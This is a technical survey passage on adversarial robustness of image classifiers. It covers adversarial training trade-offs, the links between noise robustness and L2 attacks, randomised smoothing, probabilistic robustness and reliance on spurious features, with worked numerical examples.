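Even when the model can represent a perfectly robust classifier, adversarial training can make robustness worse. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for data with one informative input, equal to yr/2 for label y, and d − 1 inputs of pure noise. The attacker can change the informative input by less than r/2, so a classifier that uses only this input never fails. But when there are fewer examples than noise inputs, a classifier can also fit the training labels using the noise. The robust error of the largest-margin classifier then rises steadily with the size of the attack used in training. The result also holds for L1 attacks of the same size.

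Suppose the informative input is 6y, there are 999 noise inputs with variance 1, and the training set has 50 examples. The noise alone can separate these examples with a margin of about √(999/50), or 4.5. Ordinary training therefore weights the informative input and the best noise direction in the ratio 6 to 4.5. Training against an attack of size 4.5 cuts the informative input's margin to 1.5 but hardly affects the noise, so the ratio becomes 1.5 to 4.5. On new examples under the same attack, the error is about 2% after ordinary training and about 31% after training against the attack.

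Training against L∞ attacks instead would solve the problem here. By the dual-norm formula, an L∞ attack of size 0.6 lowers every margin by 0.6 times the L1 norm of the weights. The noise weights can raise the average training margin by at most their L1 norm times the largest average product of a noise input and the label. These averages have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the largest of the 999 is below 0.6 about 98% of the time. When it is, any weight on the noise lowers the average margin under attack more than it raises it, so training puts all the weight on the informative input. In this data, L∞ training therefore gives perfect L1 robustness, while L1 training reduces it.

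Clarysse and colleagues found a similar effect of sample size on CIFAR-10, using attacks that cover part of the image with a 2 × 2 black mask. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of the data and a lower one on large subsets.

More data can also do harm if the training method fits noise exactly. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies functions that pass through every noisy training point. An attacker can move a new input to the training point within reach whose recorded value has the largest error, and the function will reproduce that error. With ten points in reach, the largest error is typically about 1.8 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it is about 3.4. Peng and Yang prove that every exact fit has this weakness, whichever Lp norm limits the attack, while methods that smooth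 out the noise can avoid it.

The optimiser can add another difficulty. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) shows that, for a least-squares problem, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust solution, whereas ordinary training without noise does not have this difficulty.

### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

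Robust error alone does not distinguish a faulty model from an attack that changes the correct answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate the two when the true labels depend on a linear score w₀·x. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer but not this score. For a model with weights w, the largest margin that a consistent attack of size ε can remove is

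ε · min over ν of ‖w − νw₀‖\*,

compared with ε‖w‖\* for an unrestricted attack. If w is a multiple of w₀, consistent attacks have no effect.

The formula covers one norm at a time, but applying it to each of two norms can show that a model is vulnerable to two attacks for different reasons. Suppose only the first of 100 inputs matters, so w₀ = (1, 0, …, 0), and training produces w = (1, 0.1, …, 0.1).

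| Attack of size 1 | Margin removed, any attack | Margin removed, consistent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| L1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Nearly all the L∞ vulnerability comes from the unnecessary weights, so a better model could remove it. Most of the L1 vulnerability comes from changes to the one input that determines the label. This division is somewhat strict, because a perturbation can change the true score without changing the true label. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat their consistent error as a lower bound on the error from attacks that preserve the label, and the usual robust error as an upper bound.

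They also derive exact error formulas for Gaussian data as the numbers of inputs, model features and examples grow in fixed proportion. Adding features can improve overall robustness while making some inputs more vulnerable to consistent attacks. Whether adding them helps or hurts depends on the error measure and the model's current size.

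## Random noise and worst-case L2 perturbations

For a linear classifier, the error rate on an image under random noise determines the size of the smallest L2 change to that image that causes an error, so robustness to random noise can't conflict with robustness to worst-case L2 changes on that image. For a nonlinear classifier, the smallest such change can be larger or smaller than the noise error rate would imply. How well the linear result applies to trained networks therefore depends on how close to flat their decision boundaries are.

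### From an error rate to a distance

Take a linear classifier that is correct on an image x with margin m = y(w·x + b). Add noise n drawn from N(0, σ²I), so that every input receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. The margin becomes m + y(w·n). A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so w·n has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The classifier therefore makes an error with probability

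μ = Φ( −m / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The L2 distance from x to the boundary is m/‖w‖₂, which gives

distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with 1% error at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of inputs d, but the typical length of the noise is σ√d. With three inputs, that length is about 0.17. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Only the part of the noise that points along w affects the score, and its standard deviation is 0.1 for any number of inputs.

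The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls.

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), Ford and colleagues calculate that a linear model needs an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ before its nearest error is more than 5 away.

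For a given image, robustness to isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions, and robustness to L2 attacks increase together. But averages over a test set can rank two linear classifiers differently on the two measures. Suppose one input always equals 0.3y, and another equals 0.2y on half of the examples and y on the rest. A classifier that uses only the first input withstands every L2 attack of size 0.25, while one that uses only the second withstands them on half of the examples. Under noise with σ = 0.5, however, the first classifier is right 73% of the time and the second 82%, because the second's higher accuracy on examples far from its decision boundary outweighs its lower accuracy on the close ones.

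The formula also gives little information about robustness in other norms. If a linear CIFAR-10 classifier's boundary is 0.23 away in L2, its nearest error in L∞ is 59/255 away if it uses a single input coordinate and about 1/255 away if it weights all coordinates equally. In L1, the single-coordinate classifier's nearest error is 0.23 away and the equal-weight classifier's is 12.9 away. All these classifiers have the same error rate in Gaussian noise, so a noise test can't show whether a linear classifier is robust in L1 at the expense of L∞ or the reverse.

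### Worst-case changes within a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) study perturbations between random noise and a worst-case attack. They draw a random m-dimensional subspace and look for the shortest change within it that alters the classifier's answer. If m = 1, the attacker can only move along one random line. If m equals the input dimension d, the attacker can move in any direction, and the shortest change has the worst-case length, r\*.

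For a linear classifier, a step inside the subspace changes the score only through the part of w that lies in the subspace. A random subspace contains on average a fraction m/d of the squared length of w, so the attacker needs a change about

√(d/m) · r\*

long. For r\* = 0.23 and d = 3,072, this gives the following lengths.

| Dimensions open to the attacker | Approximate length needed |
|---|---|
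| 3,072 | 0.23 |
| 307 | 0.74 |
| 31 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 13 |

An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as the worst case, which may still be too small to notice in a detailed image. For subspaces of at least 250 dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues' bounds stay within about 15% of this formula when the constants are set so that the bounds hold for at least 70% of subspaces in a two-class problem. The bounds are much wider for a single random line, because the line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

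The √d factor for random directions agrees with the half-space formula. Gaussian noise with σ = r\* has a typical length of √d · r\* and causes an error with probability Φ(−1), or about 16%.

Fawzi and colleagues then extend the result to curved boundaries. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. R is the radius of the smallest of these balls over the whole boundary, and the curvature κ is 1/R, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. They apply this definition to pairs of classes because the overall boundary can have sharp corners where three classes meet, even for a linear model.

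Their condition is that, for every class whose boundary is reasonably close,

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d),

where r is the distance to that boundary and ζ is a constant that is close to 1 when m is large. The √(d/m) formula then still holds up to constant factors.

The factor m/d comes from squaring the distance the attacker travels. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from its tangent by about s²/(2R). The attacker travels about √(d/m) · r, so the bend is roughly (d/m) · r²/(2R). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (d/m) · r/2.

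This condition is strict when m is small. With r = 0.23 on CIFAR-10, it requires a radius of at least 115 for subspaces with 1% of the dimensions and at least 3,500 for a single random line. For comparison, opposite corners of the space of possible images are 55 apart.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ directly in so many dimensions, so they tested the formula's predictions on four image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For 1,000 images per classifier, they divided the shortest change found in a random subspace by √(d/m) times the shortest change found anywhere. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with a hundredth to a quarter of the dimensions. These measurements support the formula for attacks within subspaces of moderate size, but they don't include single random directions, for which the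 curvature condition is hardest to meet.

Another demonstration used a subspace built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Adding a faint combination of these words to an image made a network label it a pineapple. The subspace had only about one dimension for every 228 in the image. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the subspace was not random.

### How closely networks follow the flat-boundary prediction

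Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. One CIFAR-10 network was trained ordinarily, one on images with Gaussian noise and one against L∞ attacks. One ImageNet network was trained ordinarily and the other on noisy images. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error in L2. For a linear model, that error would be 2.33σ from the image.

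Most images were close to this prediction. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the average distance to the nearest error and the average σ that the network could withstand. Noise training had more effect on σ, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network differed most from the linear prediction, because its errors were further away than its performance on noise implied. PGD can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

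Results for individual images vary more. With noise of σ = 0.08, the model misclassified one ImageNet picture of a panda as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts an error of this kind at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so a single flat boundary did not describe all the errors around this image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081 and an actual one of 0.159. However, the stated error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 would give a prediction of 0.115. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the stated rate may have a misplaced decimal point.

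These measurements come from the January 2019 preprint. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) published the final version under the same title at ICML, a machine learning conference. Its abstract still describes adversarial examples and errors in noise as two manifestations of the same phenomenon. It adds that test error on noisy images is a practical way to evaluate defences because it takes little computation to measure.

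### Distances from noisy images

The half-space formula gives the distance from a clean image to the nearest error, but only for a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to every classifier, though it concerns the distance from noisy images instead.

Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, assuming that noise doesn't change the correct label. Let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of x falls in E, with μ below one half. The inequality states that, for every ε ≥ 0,

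Pr[ a noisy copy is within ε of E ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ ).

The right side equals one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies are within that distance of an error, and the median distance can't exceed it. Equality holds when E is a half-space, so for a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as possible.

For any classifier with a 1% error rate in noise of σ = 0.1, the median L2 distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most 0.23. Raising that median to 0.5 requires an error rate below 3 in 10 million at the same noise level. A defence that moves errors away from noisy images must therefore reduce the error rate in noise.

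None of this limits how far the clean image can be from the nearest error. Suppose a classifier is correct on everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong on everything further away. The length of noise with σ = 0.1 varies very little around 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time. The median noisy copy is only 0.17 from the nearest error, which is within the bound of 0.23. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the half-space formula predicts.

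A classifier can also be robust to random noise but vulnerable to L2 attacks. If its only errors lie in a ball of radius 0.01 whose centre is 0.05 from the clean image, noise almost never reaches them, but an L2 attack of size 0.05 does. So for nonlinear classifiers in general, robustness to noise and robustness to attacks on clean images don't imply each other.

Ford and colleagues compared the same five networks with the isoperimetric bound. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, used PGD to search for the nearest error to each copy, and took the median distance. The results, which may again be overestimates, were close to the bound for all five networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors further from noisy images mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

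The inequality doesn't constrain a classifier that makes no errors in noise, but training on noise doesn't produce such a classifier. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Errors were also spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand in noise.

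*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) distinguishes arguments of this kind, which start from a classifier's existing errors, from bounds that hold for every classifier because of how close together the classes lie. The theorem on mutually exclusive perturbations is a bound of the second kind, so a classifier cannot avoid it by making fewer errors in noise.

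### An MNIST network that resists attacks but not noise

Ford and colleagues found one clear exception to the link between adversarial training and noise robustness. A well-known MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks classified fewer test images correctly than an ordinary network did under Gaussian noise and two other kinds of noise.

| Change to the images | Ordinary network | L∞-trained network |
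|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9 | 78.2 |
| Pepper noise, rate 0.2 | 81.4 | 27.5 |
| Gaussian noise in the 100 directions in which the data vary most | 63.3 | 47.1 |
| Random local shifts of pixels | 89.5 | 93.2 |

They attribute the exception to thresholds in the network, like those Tramèr and Boneh found in their own L∞-trained MNIST network. An L∞ attack of size 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above a threshold of 0.3, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 raises about 16% of black pixels above it, which is roughly a hundred pixels in a typical digit. Thresholds make the boundary far from flat, so the half-space formula no longer applies.

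This exception also limits the use of noise as a test for false defences. Ford and colleagues measured several published ImageNet defences, including image compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These defences relied on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test would have exposed them with little computation, but it would also have rejected the MNIST network, which does withstand L∞ attacks. Good performance in noise also does not guarantee robustness to other corruptions, since both noise training and adversarial training lowered accuracy under fog and reduced contrast.

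### Turning noise robustness into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing extends the link between robustness to noise and robustness to L2 attacks to any classifier, however curved its decision boundary, by changing how the classifier makes predictions. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g predicts the class that f chooses most often for noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible L2 robustness guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian noise.

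Suppose there are two classes and f gives the correct one on a noisy copy of x with probability p, where p is above one half. Then g stays correct under every L2 change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

This radius equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ) with μ = 1 − p, the same formula as for a half-space. If f correctly classifies 99% of the noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1, g classifies that input correctly under every perturbation with L2 norm up to 0.23.

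To prove this, take any change δ and ask which base classifier, among all those that are right with probability p around x, would do worst around x + δ. It should make its errors at the points that the shift makes relatively more likely, and these are the points furthest along δ. The worst base classifier is therefore a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. Around x + δ, it is right with probability

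Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With more than two classes, if p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, the radius is

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

The guarantee applies to g, not f. If f has a small region of errors near x, noisy copies of x rarely land in it, so it hardly affects the vote. If f is a linear binary classifier, g gives the same answers as f, and R is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary.

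These probabilities can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from random samples. The resulting guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. In their ImageNet results, certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images for which g is correct and the guarantee covers the stated radius. The last column converts that radius to L∞ for images of 224 × 224 pixels.

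| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | L∞ radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19 | 57 | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 | 2.0/255 |

More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to recognise. With less noise, the base classifier has to be almost perfect to certify a large radius. For example, certifying a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5 requires it to classify all but about 3 in 100,000 noisy copies of an image correctly.

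The L∞ radii are small because of the number of inputs. For p above 2, a change with Lp norm ε can have an L2 norm of up to ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p), so a guarantee for L2 changes up to R covers all Lp changes only up to

R · d^(1/p − 1/2).

An L2 guarantee of radius R covers L∞ changes up to R/√d, and √d is about 388 here. Covering L∞ changes of 4/255, a common limit in ImageNet experiments, would take an L2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. For p below 2, the L2 guarantee covers all Lp changes up to the full radius R.

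A better proof can't enlarge the L∞ radius without using more information about f. Cohen and colleagues showed that for every perturbation with L2 norm greater than R, there is a base classifier with the same class probabilities for which the perturbation changes g's prediction. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee therefore covers exactly the perturbations in an L2 ball. They suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms.

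Higher resolution partly offsets this because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images can tolerate stronger noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. If a 224 × 224 image is an enlarged version of a 56 × 56 one, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. The usable σ and R could then grow by a factor of four, as √d does. In this favourable case, the L∞ radius stays constant instead of shrinking.

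### Withstanding most perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, define a goal between average and worst-case robustness. They fix a distribution over the allowed perturbations, such as the uniform distribution on a ball, and a tolerance ρ. A classifier h fails on an example x with label y if

Pr[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ,

where the probability is over δ. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier has to withstand 99% of the perturbations of each example. As ρ goes to zero, the requirement approaches ordinary robustness.

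They analysed Gaussian classes with means yμ and variance 1 in every direction, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an L2 ball of radius ε smaller than ‖μ‖₂. For a linear classifier, the boundary cuts off a cap of this ball containing the perturbations that cause an error on a given example. The classifier passes if the cap contains at most a fraction ρ of the ball, so the boundary must be at least some distance v from the example. For ρ = 0, v equals ε. For any fixed ρ between 0 and one half, v shrinks like ε/√d as the dimension d grows, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre.

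Suppose the classes are equally common, ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 1. The best linear classifier then has 2.3% error on unperturbed data and 15.9% error under a worst-case attack, for any dimension d. Its error with a 1% tolerance falls towards 2.3% as d grows.

| Dimension | Required distance v | Error with ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| 3,072 | 0.04 | 2.5% |

Robey and colleagues prove that the gap between this error and the lowest possible ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for every fixed positive ρ, but doesn't vanish for ρ = 0. They report the same result for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The penalty formula for regression under L2 attacks, (|r| + ε‖β‖₂)², shows why, because the worst change moves the prediction by ε‖β‖₂, while a random change of at most the same size usually moves it by only about ε‖β‖₂/√d. If |r|, ε and ‖β‖₂ are all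 1 and d is 3,072, the worst change raises the squared error from 1 to 4, but 99% of random changes leave it below 1.1.

These results keep ε fixed as the dimension d grows. If each input coordinate may instead change by a fixed amount, the L2 length of the perturbations grows like √d, which cancels the advantage.

Robey and colleagues train a network by drawing random perturbations of each image and minimising the average loss on the worst fraction ρ of them. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for perturbations up to 8/255 in L∞, as percentages of test images. The third column gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

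| Training | No change | At least 99% of random changes | Worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Best adversarial method tested | 84.8 | 82.9 | 50.0 |
| Probabilistic | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

Probabilistic training improved robustness to random changes and kept nearly all of the ordinary accuracy, but the network had almost no robustness to attacks. This is consistent with the half-space model. Uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per input coordinate. For a linear classifier with many weights of similar size, a 1% error rate under this noise means the boundary is about 0.04 away in L2 distance. An L∞ attack with the same limit can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, so it can easily cross that boundary.

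## When adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features

Core features predict the label in every setting, while spurious features predict it in the training data but may fail elsewhere. In photographs of birds, the bird's shape is a core feature and the water or land behind it is a spurious one. A classifier that relies on the background does well when the background matches the type of bird, but fails on a duck photographed on land. Norm-bounded attacks don't break the correlation between background and label, but training against these attacks can change how much a classifier relies on the background. Two papers analyse this effect with Gaussian models, and they partly disagree about L∞ training.

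### A regression model with core and spurious inputs

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies linear regression with inputs x drawn from N(0, Σ). The target is y = w₀·x plus noise, where w₀ is zero on every spurious input. These inputs correlate with the core inputs but add no information about y once the core inputs are known. With unlimited data, ordinary training therefore gives the spurious inputs no weight.

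An attack of size ε raises the squared error through the dual norm of the weights, as in the earlier regression formula. The prediction errors are Gaussian here, so their average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation σ. The adversarial loss is therefore

σ² + 1.60·εσ‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*².

The paper's theorem gives this in an equivalent form for any Lp attack and shows that the loss is convex in w. It assumes Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian noise, a linear target, and a loss averaged over the whole distribution instead of a finite sample. The analysis also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, which suits a background better than the colour of the object. The theorem does not determine how much weight moves to the spurious inputs, which Moayeri and colleagues work out by reasoning about the attacker's choices and minimising the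 loss numerically.

Adversarial training shrinks the core weights, which leaves part of y unexplained. A correlated spurious input can predict some of that part, but giving it weight may raise the penalty. With one core and one spurious input, the three norms differ as follows:

- Under an L1 attack, the penalty depends on the largest weight, so the spurious weight costs nothing until it exceeds the core weight.
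- Under an L2 attack, a small spurious weight b next to a core weight a raises the norm by only about b²/(2a), while the fit improves in proportion to b. Some spurious weight therefore always helps.
- Under an L∞ attack, the penalty adds up the absolute weights, so a unit of weight costs the same on either input. Moving weight to the spurious input helps only if its covariance with the core input exceeds the core input's variance.

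If ρ is the correlation between the two inputs and s is the spurious input's standard deviation divided by the core input's, the L∞ condition is ρs > 1. The spurious input must therefore have a larger standard deviation than the core input, but a larger one is not always enough. With ρ = 0.8, for example, it must be more than 1.25 times as large.

The table gives the weights that minimise the adversarial loss for attacks of size 1. The core input has standard deviation 1, y equals the core input plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, and ρ is 0.8. The last two columns give the mean squared error without an attack, first with the correlation intact and then with the spurious input independent of the core input.

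| Attack in training | Spurious scale s | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error, intact | Error, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| L∞ | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.38 |

A model given only the core input would have a weight of 0.47 under any of the three attacks. The L1 and L2 models do better than this model while the correlation holds and worse once it breaks. In the last row, L∞ training moves all the weight to the spurious input, and breaking the correlation then makes the model worse than one that always predicts zero, whose error is 1.01. The weights also depend on the attack budget. With an L∞ attack of size 0.5 and the same scale of 3, they are 0.84 and 0.03.

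Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with two core and three spurious inputs. They measured reliance as the spurious inputs' share of the squared weights. This share rose with the attack budget under L1 and L2 attacks, but under L∞ attacks only after they enlarged the spurious inputs. Strong L1 attacks make all the weights equal, so the share levels off at 60%, the fraction of inputs that are spurious. They then disturbed the correlations at random and compared models trained on all inputs with models trained on the core inputs alone. The models trained on all inputs sometimes had lower error before this shift, but the shift always hurt them more.

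### Backgrounds in photographs

Moayeri and colleagues used real images to compare 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. For each architecture, the adversarially trained networks covered five L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five L∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

The most direct test used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other, from an image of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much misleading backgrounds hurt a network's performance. Nine of the ten L2-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten L∞-trained networks did. The ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget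 of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. These are relative losses, which matters because the robust network was also much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images (56.1% against 75.8%).

Moayeri and colleagues found a similar result on Waterbirds, a set of composite images. In 95% of its training images, the bird appears on a matching background, with land birds on land and water birds on water. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks did.

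They also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell. L2 training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings on both datasets. L∞ training did so on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. To explain the difference, they suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale when there are many similar classes, because a smaller change is enough to make a background resemble that of a wrong class. This would fit the regression model, but they did not measure the scales.

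The evidence from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes, is harder to interpret. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks did, whereas on common corruptions the fraction was about the same for both. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious correlations that hold in ImageNet but not in ObjectNet. But ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects as well as their backgrounds.

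A spurious feature can also help against attacks as long as it stays correlated with the class. In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five. They trained networks on these images without any attack and tested them on images with the same tints. A stronger link between tint and class raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked images. This counts against the idea that adversarial vulnerability always comes from spurious features, although the tint was artificial and much easier to see than the fragile patterns discussed earlier.

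One result does not fit the regression model. Some wider ResNet-50 networks with L∞ training seemed to rely less on backgrounds than the ordinarily trained one did. In the regression model, ordinary training already gives spurious inputs zero weight, so adversarial training can't reduce reliance on them. Moayeri and colleagues did not explain this result.

### A classifier that already uses the spurious feature

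*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a classification problem in which ordinary training does use the spurious feature. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature comes from N(yμ₁, Σ₁). The spurious feature comes from N(yμ₂, Σ₂) in a fraction ζ of the training examples and from N(−yμ₂, Σ₂) in the rest. In the test data, the two groups are equally common, so the spurious feature is independent of the label.

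They measure how easy a feature is to classify by its separability,

m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ,

which they call its Mahalanobis distance. For a single input, m is the square of the mean divided by the standard deviation, so m = 4 means that each class centre lies two standard deviations from zero. The core feature is noisy in this model, so a spurious feature with ζ above one half improves accuracy on the training distribution and receives some weight.

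*On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) had already solved the case without an attack, and it shows how much separability matters. With ζ = 0.999, the best linear classifier for the training data has 52.8% accuracy on balanced test data if the core separability is 2 and the spurious separability is 5, 82.7% if both are 5, and 97.0% if the core separability is 5 and the spurious separability is 2.

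To add an attack, Wang and colleagues use two stages. They fit a classifier to clean data and move every training example by ε in the direction that most lowers that classifier's margin. They then fit another classifier to the altered data and test it on clean, balanced data. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the core and spurious parts of the attack direction, so that the attack adds −yεδ₁ and −yεδ₂ to the two features. Define

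n₁ = μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ₁,  n₂ = μ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹δ₂,  n₃ = δ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ₁ + δ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹δ₂,

D = m₁ + c²m₂ − 2εn₁ − 2cεn₂ + ε²n₃.

The final classifier's accuracy on a group is then

Φ( [ m₁ − εn₁ + s(cm₂ − εn₂) ] / √D ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier, and s is +1 if the spurious feature agrees with the label and −1 if it does not. The number c sets the weight on the spurious feature and solves

c = tanh( ½ ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − (m₁ − 2εn₁ − cεn₂ + ε²n₃)(cm₂ − εn₂)/D ).

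The paper's statements of these two results contain misprints, and the versions here follow from its proofs. Accuracy on balanced data is the mean of the two group accuracies.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the formulas for features with unit variance, means between 0.5 and 3, and an L∞ budget of 0.01. They multiplied the L2 budget by √d, where d is the number of inputs, to make the attacks comparable. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, both attacks could lower balanced accuracy. L∞ perturbations could raise balanced accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate.

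Three examples with one input per feature show the pattern. The L∞ budget is 0.1, ten times the paper's, because the changes would otherwise be too small to see. The L2 budget is 0.14. The figures give the percentage of balanced test examples classified correctly.

| Training data | No attack | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.7, m₁ = 1, m₂ = 1 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| ζ = 0.95, m₁ = 4, m₂ = 1 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
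| ζ = 0.95, m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4 | 63.0 | 57.9 | 57.8 |

The gains from L∞ training are much smaller than the losses in the bottom row. The gains arise because the L∞ attack subtracts 0.1 from both features. Over the training data, the spurious feature's average in the direction of the label is only (2ζ − 1)μ₂. In the top row this is 0.4, so the attack removes a quarter of it but only a tenth of the core feature's mean of 1, and the classifier shifts weight to the core feature. In the bottom row, the spurious feature's average is 1.8 and the core feature's is still 1, so the core feature loses proportionally more. This comparison is only a rough guide. If ζ is 0.95 and both means are 2, it predicts that L∞ training slightly reduces reliance on the spurious feature, but in the exact solution reliance slightly increases.

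### How good the two-stage approximation is

Adversarial training recomputes the attack as the model changes, whereas the two-stage procedure attacks only the initial classifier. For linear models and L∞ attacks, this difference often doesn't affect the result. The worst L∞ perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so if the initial and final classifiers have weights of the same signs, the altered data are the worst case for the final classifier too. Any other classifier would have at least as high a loss on these data, and at least as high a loss again under its own worst-case attack. The final classifier is therefore an exact solution of adversarial training. This argument applies to all three L∞ results in the table.

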